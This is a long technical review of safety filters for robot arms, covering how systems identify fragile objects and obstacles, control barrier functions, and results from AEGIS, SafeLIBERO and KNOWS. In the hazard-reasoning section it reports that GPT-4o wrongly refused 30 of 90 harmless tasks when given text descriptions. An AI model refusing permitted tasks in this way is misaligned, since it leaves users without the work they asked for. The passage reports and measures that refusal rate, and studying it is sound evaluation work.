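Most of the rules so far name the thing to avoid, such as a rug, a car or a standing desk. "Be careful with fragile items" names a property instead, so the robot has to work out which objects are fragile before it can look for them. An object's usual name often isn't enough to tell. A porcelain cup is likely to break if the robot knocks it off the table, but a plastic cup isn't. Thickness and handling matter too. A champagne flute can crack in a firm grip, even though a glass tabletop can hold a stack of books.

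The rule also has no fixed cutoff. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) defines fragility as how easily an object breaks, and relies on comparisons between objects because people find it hard to give fragility an absolute value from a picture. *PhysBench* (2025), a test of physical understanding, also includes questions about which of several objects is the least brittle. Comparisons rank objects, but the robot still needs a cutoff for "fragile". *Agentic RAG-VLM* (2026) gives each of 12 simulated household objects a fragility number: 0.1 for a plastic bottle, 0.3 for a ceramic cup, 0.8 for a glass vase and 0.9 for a wine glass. With a cutoff of 0.5, a robot would protect the vase and the wine glass but treat the ceramic cup like the plastic bottle, though the cup's owner would probably want it protected too.

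An engineer can ground the rule by giving a detector or a map the text query "fragile object", or by having software list the objects in the room and a language model pick out the fragile ones.

### Searching for "fragile object"

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how well 3D methods respond to queries about attributes in *OpenScan*. They added 341 attributes to a set of room scans and left the object's name out of each query, as in "this term is made of wood". The best of four methods that outline separate objects had an average precision of 23.7% for ordinary object names, 28.3% for materials and only 12.8% for properties such as "soft".

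Zhao and colleagues attribute the good result for materials partly to the short list of ten. But the list of properties had only 19, so its length can't explain why properties did so badly. A likelier reason is that captions often mention visible materials like wood but seldom mention that something could break. In one failure, the method recognized a piano but not the attribute "this term has 88 keys", which CLIP scored lower than the name.

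Even the 12.8% doesn't show that a method can tell a fragile cup from a sturdy one. The property labels came from ConceptNet, a common-knowledge database that links properties to kinds of object, so every pillow in the test is labelled "soft" and a method could match them to that label just by recognizing pillows. Only the material queries test differences between two objects of the same kind, because annotators labelled each object's material by hand.

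An engineer could therefore replace "fragile" with queries for "glass" and "porcelain". *The devil is in the fine-grained details* (Bianchi, Carrara and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this kind of query, in which a detector must choose between a correct description and others with an attribute changed. *Vision-Language Model for Object Detection and Segmentation* (2025) reports that detectors do better on colour and material in this test than on pattern and transparency. But material is only a rough guide to fragility, because a query for "glass" would also return the windows and the thick tabletop, and it would miss an egg.

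### Listing the objects first

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach to keep a robot arm from actions such as carrying water over a laptop. The system first builds a 3D object map from 50 to 200 images with depth readings, much as ConceptGraphs does. It then compares each object's embedding with the category names in ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scans, and assigns the closest name.

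GPT-4o writes the rules from these names, so the open-vocabulary map becomes a fixed list of categories just before the system uses it. An object that isn't on the list still gets the closest name. If the map correctly labels a porcelain cup and a plastic cup "cup", the language model can't tell them apart and can only go by what cups are usually like. A direct query for "fragile object" uses each cup's own embedding, which may contain some information about its material.

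For each object in the scene, GPT-4o receives the object's name, the name of the object in the gripper and a short description of the scene. If the arm is holding a cup of water near a laptop, GPT-4o's output labels the position "above" the laptop as unsafe and specifies that the arm should move cautiously near the laptop and that the cup should not rotate.

To block the space above the laptop, the software copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copies up beyond the arm's workspace and fits a smooth closed surface around both sets. In the simplest case the surface is an ellipsoid with half-widths a, b and c, and the control barrier function is

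h = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)² − 1

where x, y and z give the gripper's position relative to the centre. It is zero on the surface and negative inside. The system has 12 spatial relations in total, and "no candle below a balloon" works the same way with the region extended downwards.

The caution rule lowers the speed at which the arm may approach this surface but leaves the region the same size. In one demonstration, Brunke and colleagues limited the rate at which h may fall to h² normally and to h²/4 with caution. Suppose a is 0.2 metres and the gripper is 0.3 metres from the centre along the x axis. Then h is 1.25 and falls by 15 per metre of approach, so the speed limit is about 0.10 metres per second normally and 0.026 with caution. The arm therefore approaches a wine glass slowly but can still come very close, so an error of a few centimetres in the glass's position could cause a collision.

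The tilt rule is weaker than the other two. The filter adds a penalty for turning the gripper away from its orientation at pick-up, but it may still tilt the cup if the other constraints leave no better option. The penalty cut the median rotation speed by 75%. When the rule should apply depends on whether the cup is full, and a camera may be unable to see inside. The robot in *VLA-Touch* (2025) lifts the cup slightly and measures the force on its fingertips, which is about twice as high for a full cup as for an empty one.

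The hardware tests used a Franka arm that a person steered remotely, with five runs for each combination of scene and held object. The table gives the average share of time the arm spent violating any constraint. It leaves out two combinations, a dry sponge and an empty gripper, which had no semantic rules.

| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter only | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
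| Books | cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Laptop, books | cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| Balloons, paper towel | cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |

The zero violation counts are good evidence that the filter enforces the rules it receives, but they provide little evidence about perception, because a violation here means entering a region that the system itself built. If the map had labelled the laptop "box" and GPT-4o had proposed no rule against holding water above a box, the arm could have carried the cup over the laptop without a recorded violation. Brunke and colleagues don't report how often the map had a wrong label or position. In their test of GPT-4o on more than 50 rules, it found 99% of them, and 60% of the rules it proposed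 were correct. They had adjusted the prompt on a validation set until it was accurate enough, so results on new scenes may be worse.

Fragile items appear only in a later test with five kitchen tasks, where a learned policy moved the arm. The filter kept the arm within its constraints, but the test again measured the filter's margins, not whether the system identified the right items as fragile.

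Other systems set the safety margin directly from an object's category. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enlarges people in the map before computing distances, which gives them a wider margin than boxes. The porcelain cup and the plastic cup would get the same margin here too. A wrong label can do more harm than a narrow margin, because the software can leave out objects whose category isn't on its list of relevant obstacles. Wrong labels may also persist. Each matching observation adds to a label's weight and each conflicting one subtracts from it. The software replaces the label only when the weight drops below zero. If all observations had equal confidence, it would take 11 correct ones to change a label after ten wrong ones.

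### Judging fragility from the picture

A vision-language model can assess the cup itself from an image. In *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers*, Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy use GPT-4o to sort the objects in a photograph of a cluttered table into four groups: no contact, gentle contact, any contact, and objects the robot must not move things over. These groups are more useful than the label "fragile" because they specify how the robot should be careful with each object. In one run with a real arm, the robot pushed past a plush toy and kept away from a porcelain mug.

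GPT-4o makes these choices once, at the start, so a mistake lasts for the whole run. The simulated tests don't measure such mistakes because the researchers assigned the contact rules at random instead of taking them from GPT-4o. In those tests, the policy completed 78.5% of runs with six objects safely. In the real runs, the researchers also marked points on each object by hand for the software to track.

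*Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) indirectly measures how well vision-language models judge fragility. The models saw one photograph of an object and estimated the smallest grip force that would lift it. The researchers measured the true value with a soft-fingered gripper that started at 0.25 newtons and tightened each time the object slipped. They counted an estimate as excessive if it was more than three times the true value or 4 newtons above it.

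In tests with 30 objects, Gemini 3 Flash chose an appropriate force in 63% of grasps. It chose an excessive force in 44% of grasps of fragile objects over 100 grams and in 20% of grasps of lighter ones. An object may survive an excessive force, so these figures aren't breakage rates. But the model estimated between 3.6 and 7.0 newtons for a champagne glass that needed 1.0, and that much force could well break it.

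The models usually recognized the object. They overestimated the force for the champagne glass because they assumed it was slippery and needed a firm grip, but the gripper's soft fingers held it well. The overestimates are therefore weak evidence that models can't judge fragility. The models often recognized that light fragile objects were delicate and kept the force near the gripper's minimum.

Adding records of earlier grasps to the model's input, covering seven similar objects and their measured forces, reduced excessive force estimates from 34% to 1.3% of all grasps. Estimates that were too low rose from 3% to 11.3%, but a slip sensor let the robot recover the grasp in every such case. This is a good tradeoff for fragile objects, since a robot can tighten a weak grip but can't repair a cracked glass.

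Some properties that matter for safe handling aren't visible. A full opaque bottle looks the same as an empty one. An opened box of crackers looks sturdy, and a model given no examples chose 2.75 times the necessary force, which crushed it. In *How Firm Should a Grasp Be?*, Beveridge and Nayar (2026) have the robot estimate mass, elasticity and friction by touch while it grasps, because precise values are seldom available in advance. The robot has only the camera for judging objects it is supposed to avoid touching, such as a wine glass beside the plate it is reaching for.

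### Hazards between two objects

Whether an object needs protection can also depend on what the robot is holding. A laptop is at risk from a cup of coffee but not from a toy cube. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that handles such pairs. GPT-4o receives the task and the camera image, rather than a list of object names, and either rejects the task or returns hazards in four parts, such as "cup, laptop, spill hazard, avoid above".

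SAM 3 then outlines both objects, and a depth camera supplies their 3D positions. For "avoid above", the software extends the laptop's points upwards into a pillar. It counts the points in each small cube of space and blurs the counts into a smooth density ρ. The edge of the forbidden region lies where the density equals a reference value:

ρ_ref = β × (median density at the hazard's points)

The developer chooses β, a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the laptop the robot protects. With β = 1, half of the points have a density below the median and fall outside the region. Most of them would be near the edges, where blurring lowers the density. A smaller β includes more of the edges but also blocks more free space around the laptop. The filter checks the corners, face centres and middle of a box around the cup to account for the cup's size.

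The comparison in simulation used three scenes with a preventable hazard and a harmless version of each. A run was a safe success if the robot finished the task without entering the hazard region. The table's last column is the average over the three harmless scenes.

| What the system uses | Drawer with plant | Cup and laptop | Dripping steak | Harmless scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and task | 80% | 60% | 58% | 97% |
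| Text description and task | 0% | 7% | 0% | 67% |
| Task only | 0% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 10% | 0% | 100% |

Over all six scenes, the new system had a safe success rate of 81.4%, compared with 51.7% for obstacle avoidance alone. In the scenes with a hazard, obstacle avoidance alone averaged 3% and the new system averaged 66%, still failing in about a third of those runs.

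The two language-only versions did badly even with the harmless drawer, succeeding in 3% and 27% of runs, because they failed to name the target object. With the steak, every alternative finished all its runs but carried the meat through the hazard region every time. The new system finished 76% of its steak runs and kept out of the region in 58%. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues don't separate the remaining failures into wrong masks, wrong depth and filter problems. Some errors probably arise because the system relies on a single image taken from the front at the start, so it can't detect the backs of objects or any later movement.

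A separate test compared images with text descriptions more directly. With the same structured answers available, GPT-4o wrongly refused 30 of 90 harmless tasks when given a description of the scene and none when given an image of it. This is fairly strong evidence for using images, at least with GPT-4o.

On a real arm, the system moved the coffee cup safely in all five runs and the steak in four of five, with no violations. With obstacle avoidance alone, the arm moved each object safely in one of five runs. The sample is small, and neither task involved a fragile glass object, which would have been harder to locate.

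### When the glass is in the wrong place

A robot can identify a wine glass as fragile and still fail to protect it. *TransGraspNet* (2026) explains that consumer depth cameras use infrared light, which passes through transparent objects or reflects off them as it would off a mirror. The camera may then return no depth for the glass, or the depth of whatever is behind it.

Suppose a glass stands 0.6 metres ahead of the camera and 0.2 metres to the right, but the camera measures through it to a wall 1.5 metres ahead. When the software converts the pixels into a position, it places the glass 1.5 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the right. The label and mask are correct, but the forbidden region is at the wall, so the arm can hit the glass.

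This also makes the ray-casting check that some maps use to delete objects that have moved less reliable. If the camera measures the wall through a glass vase, the map could delete the vase even though it is still there.

Software can try to repair the depth image using the colour image, but many methods assume that the two have edges in the same places. This assumption fails when a patterned wall is visible through a glass, because the colour image shows the wall's edges where the glass has none. *TransGraspNet* reduces the influence of the colour image in such places. *SeeClear* (2026) instead uses an image generator to make transparent objects look opaque before the image goes to a depth model, which improved the results of both depth models it tested.

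*Monocular One-Shot Metric-Depth Alignment for RGB-Based Robot Grasping* (2025) measured the error in software's estimates of depth from colour images. To get the true depths, the researchers replaced each of ten transparent objects with an opaque one of the same shape in the same place. For objects standing on a table, 73% of the estimates were within about 5% of the true depth, and the average error was 2.3 centimetres. For objects lying in a tote, 57% were within 5%. At a distance of 0.6 metres, 5% is 3 centimetres. An error of that size may be small enough for picking up a bottle with a suction cup, but it could cause a gripper that was meant to pass 2 centimetres from a wine glass to knock it over.

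Missing depth is easier to fill in for flat glass than for curved glass. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* (2026) assumes that most windows, glass doors and glass tabletops are flat, which helps to fill in their depth, but a wine glass is curved. The correct depth is also hard to define, because a pixel on a glass has at least two depths, one for the glass and one for what lies behind it. *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass* (2025) collected 1,500 images of transparent objects and labelled only which surfaces are nearer, because accurate distances to each layer weren't available. These labels don't give the distance to the nearest surface, which a safety filter needs.

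For a glass on a wooden table, the robot could avoid the problem by measuring the table instead. The bottom of the mask shows where the glass touches the wood, and the depth camera can measure the wood around it. The software could then put a forbidden region as tall as a typical wine glass above that spot. This wouldn't work if another object hid the base, or if the table were also made of glass.

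## AEGIS: naming the obstacle for a robot arm

A VLA policy learns to put a bowl on a plate from demonstrations, few of which may include a milk carton in the way. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer called AEGIS to such a policy without retraining it. A vision-language model names the object the arm is most likely to hit, such as "red milk carton", and a detector searches for the object by that name, so the robot needs no written rule. The person presumably wants the arm to avoid everything that isn't part of the task, so the true forbidden region includes all of those objects, but AEGIS builds its inferred region around only one.

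### From a name to an ellipsoid

AEGIS gives the vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, the task instruction and one camera image, and prompts it to name exactly one object by colour and type, preferably from a supplied list. If a milk carton and a wine bottle both stand in the arm's path, the filter leaves one of them unprotected, even if the model could have recognized both. The list also makes naming easier than it would be in a kitchen, where nobody has written down the possible obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this kind of naming is too slow to repeat while the arm moves, so it happens once, at the start. If someone then moves the carton, the filter keeps protecting its old position.

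Grounding DINO searches the image for the named obstacle, and the software keeps only the highest-scoring box. This avoids the many false alarms that the detector produced in the street scenes. But if there are two red milk cartons, the software ignores one, and if a red sauce bottle scores higher than the carton, it protects the bottle instead.

Two depth cameras, one viewing the scene from behind, then supply 3D points for the region in the box. Some of these points belong to the table or whatever stands behind the carton, so the software filters the points in three steps. It removes points outside the robot's workspace, then the 20% farthest from the average position, and finally everything except the largest cluster. It then fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the remaining points.

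Removing the farthest 20% of points gets rid of stray ones, but if there are few of those, it also cuts into the object. For a cylinder 30 centimetres tall with a radius of 4 centimetres, whose points cover its side evenly, the software cuts 3 centimetres off each end. The ellipsoid mostly makes up for this because it bulges past the points it encloses. At the cylinder's true top, the ellipsoid has a radius of 3.4 centimetres, so only the outer 0.6 centimetres of the rim sticks out. The problem is worse for a mug, because trimming can remove the handle, which is farther from the middle than most of the body. If the body has a radius of 4 centimetres, an ellipsoid around the body alone reaches about 4.9 centimetres to the side, so a handle that extends to 7 centimetres would stick out by about 2 centimetres.

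Keeping only the largest cluster can lose the obstacle. A bottle lying diagonally across the image fills little of its upright bounding box. If the bounding box contains 1,000 points on the bottle and 2,000 on a storage box behind it, the software keeps the storage box. The ellipsoid then surrounds the wrong object, even though the name and the bounding box are correct. If something hides the middle of the bottle, its two ends may form separate clusters, and the software keeps only one.

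### Correcting the arm's motion

AEGIS puts a second ellipsoid around the gripper, with half-widths of 6, 12 and 11 centimetres. To measure the gap between the two ellipsoids, it places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and computes how far the obstacle's ellipsoid is from that plane. The control barrier function is

h = n · (c_o − c_g) − w_g(n) − w_o(n)

where n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, pointing away from the gripper, c_o and c_g are the centres of the obstacle's and the gripper's ellipsoids, and w_o(n) and w_g(n) are their half-widths in that direction. If the centres are 25 centimetres apart along n and the half-widths are 12 and 5, then h is 8 centimetres. A positive h means that the plane separates the ellipsoids, so they can't touch. A badly tilted plane can give a negative h even when there is a gap, so the software keeps turning the plane as the arm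 moves.

The filter then picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h. In the simulated tests, a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. At that speed, the filter starts to slow a head-on approach when the gap narrows to 2 centimetres, whereas CORE's limit of 0.25h would take effect at 80 centimetres. Correcting late lets the policy work close to obstacles, as it must on a crowded table. But if the ellipsoid is more than 2 centimetres out of place, the arm may reach the carton at full speed, unless the margin around the gripper covers the error.

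### What Theorem 1 proves

Theorem 1 in *VLSA* states that the filtered actions keep the gripper from hitting the obstacle if the safety assessment is accurate, the points are filtered precisely, and the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle. The plane must also separate the two ellipsoids at the start. As with the rug, the condition keeps h from becoming negative, so the plane always separates the ellipsoids. Since each ellipsoid contains its whole object, the objects can't touch either.

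Suppose the vision-language model identifies the wine bottle as the obstacle, but the arm hits the milk carton. The theorem doesn't apply because the assessment was inaccurate. The function h measured the distance to the bottle, so it may have stayed positive throughout. Hu and colleagues plot h over time and find that it stays positive as the arm nears an obstacle. This is good evidence that the controller works, but the plot could look the same if the arm knocked over the carton.

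The robot can check from its own model whether the ellipsoids start apart. It can't check the other three conditions that way, because it would need to know the true obstacle and its true shape. Complete enclosure is the containment requirement from the rug example, applied to a single object.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS to more of the arm and lists further conditions for a guarantee of this kind. The obstacle must stay still, the robot must know its own state exactly, and the filter must act continuously instead of 20 times a second. There must also be a permitted action. When there is none, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original action. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a mathematical guarantee.

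### SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built *SafeLIBERO*, a benchmark that adds obstacles to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. SafeLIBERO has 16 tasks in four groups, which vary the layout of the objects (Spatial), the desired result (Goal), the object to move (Object) or the number of steps (Long). Each task has two levels. At Level I, the obstacle is close to the object the robot has to pick up. At Level II, it is farther away but blocks the arm's path. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios has 50 episodes with slightly different positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The obstacles include moka pots, storage boxes, milk cartons, wine bottles, mugs and books.

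The software checks for collisions with only one obstacle in each scene. It records a collision if the obstacle's displacements along the three axes add up to more than 1 millimetre. This limit is strict, but it applies only to that obstacle. If a robot avoids the carton but knocks over a cup next to it, the run still counts as collision-free, so the benchmark doesn't measure the main drawback of protecting only one object.

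The unfiltered policy in the table is π0.5, a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Hu and colleagues first let the gripper move but not turn, because most of the tasks involve grasping from above. They then repeated the tests with the full range of actions.

| | Translation only: π0.5 | Translation only: with AEGIS | Full actions: π0.5 | Full actions: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
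| Collision-free | 18.7% | 77.9% | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Task completed | 50.9% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter prevents most collisions, and the robot also completes more tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that the unfiltered policy often knocks over an obstacle, which then blocks the object the robot needs.

These rates don't show how often the robot completed the task without a collision, because a run can count as completed after a collision. In one scenario, the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket with an obstacle nearby. With AEGIS, it completed 92% of the runs, but only 32% were collision-free, so in at least 60% it finished the task but disturbed the obstacle. Agarwal ran the public code with a different vision-language model and found that AEGIS was collision-free in 69.3% of runs, close to the published figure. It completed the task without a collision in 49.8% of runs,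 compared with 15.1% for the unfiltered policy.

Hu and colleagues also tested AEGIS on a real Franka arm, with two tasks at two levels each. The policy hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it, but the researchers present these results in a video and give no success rates. With Agarwal's extended filter, a smaller real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs, compared with 11 of 16 without the filter.

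### Where the remaining collisions come from

With full actions, AEGIS still had a collision in 31% of runs. Hu and colleagues attribute most of these to perception: the vision-language model named the wrong obstacle, the software put it in the wrong place, or the cleaning steps removed so many points that the modeled obstacle was too small. They add that parts of the arm other than the gripper sometimes hit things, since the filter doesn't constrain them. They don't break down the collisions by cause.

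In their translation-only tests, the collision-free rate varied by scenario, from 32% for the chocolate pudding to 100% in four others. Such large differences suggest that many errors recur across episodes of the same scene, as they would if the software trimmed the same handle each time, although a layout that always brings the forearm close to the obstacle would produce the same pattern.

Agarwal's experiments come closer to separating the causes. The table shows the share of SafeLIBERO runs with a collision, broken down by which parts of the arm the filter protected and where the filter got the obstacle's position and shape.

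| Source of position and shape | Gripper only | Gripper, wrist and forearm |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 31.3% | 25.2% |
| Simulator (exact) | 21.9% | 14.4% |

Perfect knowledge of the obstacle prevents collisions in about 10% of runs, and protecting the wrist and forearm prevents them in another 6% to 8%. Perception is a major cause of collisions, as Hu and colleagues say, but the unprotected arm matters nearly as much. Even with both improvements, one run in seven still has a collision. The filter does not protect the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the rest of the arm moves when the gripper does. Some of these collisions may be minor. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator registered contact between robot and obstacle in only 48% of the filtered runs that counted as collisions.

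Small errors in the ellipsoid's position do little harm. When Agarwal shifted it by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92% of its benefit, and at 50 millimetres it kept 73%. The median error with real detections was 21 millimetres. Placing the ellipsoid around the wrong object is a more serious error, because it can then be half a table away from the object that needs protection.

Wrong names were rare in these tests but not random. In one set of 624 episodes with a moving obstacle, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong phrase six times, and the filter protected a different object each time. These errors did not show in the overall collision rate, which was 22.4% with both the model's names and corrected ones. Even when *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) supplied the true obstacle labels, AEGIS was collision-free in only 73.0% of runs.

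In *WBAG*, Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) also supplied the correct name, but they recorded a run as unsafe if any object in the scene that the robot had no reason to touch moved by more than 1 centimetre.

| What the filter protects | No object disturbed | Task also completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper, from the named obstacle (AEGIS) | 70.9% | 51.1% |
| The same, with SAM 3 in place of Grounding DINO | 72.9% | 55.6% |
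| Gripper, from all objects outside the task | 82.8% | 46.3% |
| Whole arm and held object, from all objects outside the task | 97.4% | 59.4% |

Replacing the detector added only two percentage points, which suggests that Grounding DINO usually found the obstacle when it had the right name. Protecting more objects and more of the arm gave a much larger gain. The final system also uses shapes that fit more closely than ellipsoids, so the extra coverage doesn't account for all of that gain. The system covers the object in the gripper as well, because a robot can keep its hand clear of a bottle and still hit the bottle with the carton it is carrying. AEGIS accounts for this only roughly, with a gripper ellipsoid whose size doesn't depend on how the robot holds the object.

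All of these systems got information about which objects belonged to the task from the simulator. Without it, a system that protects everything else must again name the task objects, because a filter that treats the bowl as an obstacle will keep the robot from picking it up.

### When avoidance upsets the policy

A robot can avoid every obstacle and still fail at its task. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter sometimes pushes the gripper into positions that are rare in the demonstrations the policy was trained on, such as high above the table. From there, the policy may move erratically and never get back to the bowl. Researchers call this distribution shift. The filter can't correct it, because it only checks whether each action is safe and has no information about how to complete the task.

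Long tasks give the policy more opportunities to go wrong. With full actions, AEGIS lowered the completion rate in the Long group from 54.3% to 46.3%, though it raised the rate in the other three groups. In Agarwal's tests, the share of runs in which the robot avoided the obstacle but didn't finish the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with the wrist and forearm protected. An unfinished task is still much better than a collision, and without the filter the robot would probably have hit the obstacle in some of these runs.

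Protecting more objects can make the problem worse. When Zhen and colleagues extended the gripper's filter from one obstacle to all objects outside the task, the share of runs that were both safe and complete fell from 55.6% to 46.3%. In the Goal group, even the share of runs with no disturbed objects fell, from 86.3% to 77.3%. They don't explain this, but when the gripper swerves around one object, the forearm may hit another. Even their best system disturbed no objects but failed to finish the task in 38% of all runs.

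*DetAug* (2026) found a similar pattern with a policy that received exact object positions instead of images. AEGIS avoided most obstacles, but the runs often timed out because the policy couldn't find a way around. The policy needed to know other routes to the goal, which better vision would not have provided, so Hu and colleagues suggest training on more of the positions that a filter pushes the arm into.

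Another remedy is to correct the motion earlier. π0.5 plans ten actions at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps. AEGIS waits until the plan is finished and then corrects one action at a time, so it can react only when a collision is imminent, and the correction has to be large. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) instead checks the whole planned path after each refining step. If the path leads into an obstacle, the method makes the smallest change that avoids the collision and returns the changed plan to the policy, which adapts the remaining refining steps to it. The arm can then start to turn while the obstacle is still some way off.

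On SafeLIBERO, this raised the completion rate from 68.1% with AEGIS to 81.6%, with the largest gains on the long tasks. The collision-free rate rose from 77.9% to 82.8%. The second comparison is not quite fair, because the new method took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while the figures for AEGIS match those that Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. The exact positions may account for the whole difference in collisions, but they are less likely to explain the larger gain in completed tasks.

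## KNOWS and VLPSA: arm safety without naming the hazard

AEGIS depends on a vision-language model naming the right obstacle. But an arm usually has one object to approach at a time and many to avoid, so it may be easier to identify the one it is allowed to touch. In June 2026, Park and colleagues presented KNOWS, a filter that works out which object the arm is reaching for and treats every other object it tracks as an obstacle. KNOWS gets the target from inside the VLA policy, which was π0.5 in their tests.

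### Reading the target from one attention head

π0.5 is a transformer, a type of neural network that cuts the camera image into patches and combines information from them through components called attention heads. When the policy computes the arm's next movements, each head gives every patch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A patch with a high weight has more influence on what that head passes on.

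To find a useful head, Park and colleagues recorded every head during four runs, one for each task in the Spatial group of SafeLIBERO. They measured how much weight each head put on the object the arm was supposed to be approaching, which is the bowl before the pick-up and the plate afterwards. Only a few heads had a strong signal. They chose the best one, head 3 in layer 12, and used it for all the tests. Four runs is very little data, and the tests included those same four tasks, but they also covered three other groups of tasks.

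The filter also needs the objects' positions. At the start of a run, YOLOE, a segmentation model that the researchers fine-tuned for this purpose, outlines the movable objects. The software then uses depth readings to fit an ellipsoid around each one. After that, it keeps the ellipsoid's shape and moves only its centre as the object moves.

To score an object, the software adds up the weights of the patches it covers. A patch that the object only half covers counts for half. Large objects cover more patches, so the software divides by the object's area in the image, with both sums taken over the last few frames:

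density = (total attention on the object) / (total area of the object)

In a made-up example, a bowl gets 0.30 of the attention and covers 1,500 pixels, while a storage box gets 0.36 and covers 6,000. The box gets more attention in total, but the bowl has a higher attention density, at 2.0 per 10,000 pixels compared with 0.6 for the box. The software accepts the bowl as the target only if its lead of 1.4 reaches a set threshold. A second bowl with a density of 1.8 would cut the lead to 0.2. If the threshold were 0.5, the software would then treat everything in the scene as an obstacle, including both bowls.

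Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the policy has already done most of the computation. Finding and tracking the objects and correcting the action bring the total to 49 milliseconds per step, just within the 50 available at 20 steps per second. These timings are from a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, one reserved for the policy.

### Which mistakes are dangerous

When AEGIS fails to name a hazard, the arm can hit it. When KNOWS can't identify the target, the arm can't pick anything up, which is annoying but safe. Uncertainty in the middle of a grasp has a stranger effect. The filter requires that

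h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

where h is the gap between the gripper's ellipsoid and an obstacle's, as in AEGIS, and γ is between 0 and 1. If the gripper already overlaps the bowl by 2 centimetres and the bowl suddenly counts as an obstacle, then h is −2. With γ = 0.5, the overlap must shrink to 1 centimetre in the next step, so the filter pushes the gripper away from the bowl it was about to lift. Averaging over several frames makes this less likely. If no action meets all the conditions, the arm stops, though an obstacle that is moving could still run into it.

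The fallback doesn't help with an object that the segmentation model never finds, because that object has no ellipsoid. "Everything but the target" means everything on the software's list except the target. The whole-arm system of Zhen and colleagues, for example, used SAM 3 to find obstacles with ten fixed text queries, including "bottle", "cup" and "blue moka pot". A candle would probably match none of them.

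A confident mistake about the target is also dangerous. The filter takes its target from the policy, so if the policy heads for the wine bottle instead of the milk carton, its attention is probably on the bottle. KNOWS would then remove the bottle from the obstacles just as the arm reaches for it. In *TAG*, Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) found that when VLA policies fail in cluttered scenes, the arm often makes a plausible grasp, but slightly off target or at the wrong object. In one of their examples, π0.5's attention is spread over several distracting objects and the task fails. That might trigger KNOWS's fallback, but attention concentrated on the wrong object would not.

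Park and colleagues recorded the attention in 80 runs of the Long tasks without using it for control. Early in the run, the density on the correct target was a good predictor of success. A randomly chosen successful run had a higher density than a randomly chosen failed run 89% of the time. This could give a useful early warning. But the signal also tends to be weaker in the runs that fail, and a filter is most needed when the policy is behaving badly.

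A better policy should help. Zhou and colleagues compare π0.5's predictions for the real image and for the same image with the objects painted out, then amplify the difference. This raised π0.5's success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 95.2% to 97.9%. Nobody seems to have combined this method with KNOWS.

### Static and moving obstacles

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO's two levels of static obstacles and added a third, in which an obstacle moves adversarially between two points for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared it with a filter that places one ellipsoid around the obstacle at the start and never updates it. This filter had the advantage of using the obstacle's true outline, taken from the simulator. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 200 runs that had a collision.

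| Task group | Static, near target: fixed | KNOWS | Static, in path: fixed | KNOWS | Moving: fixed | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | 9.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | 32.0 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

With moving obstacles, KNOWS cut the average collision rate from 71% to 27% and raised the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without a collision from 26% to 56%. The fixed filter barely helped in three of the four groups. In the Goal group, for example, the robot collided in 90.0% of runs without a filter and 90.5% with the fixed one.

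With static obstacles, KNOWS did worse than the fixed filter in seven of the eight comparisons. Park and colleagues call the two comparable, and most of the gaps are small enough to be chance. The Long tasks are an exception. With an obstacle in the arm's path, KNOWS collided in 39.5% of runs and the fixed filter in 14.0%. KNOWS also completed only 35% of these tasks, compared with 47% without any filter. The researchers don't explain these results. Long tasks have several targets in sequence, which gives the attention more chances to land on the wrong object, and longer runs give the tracker more time to lose track of one.

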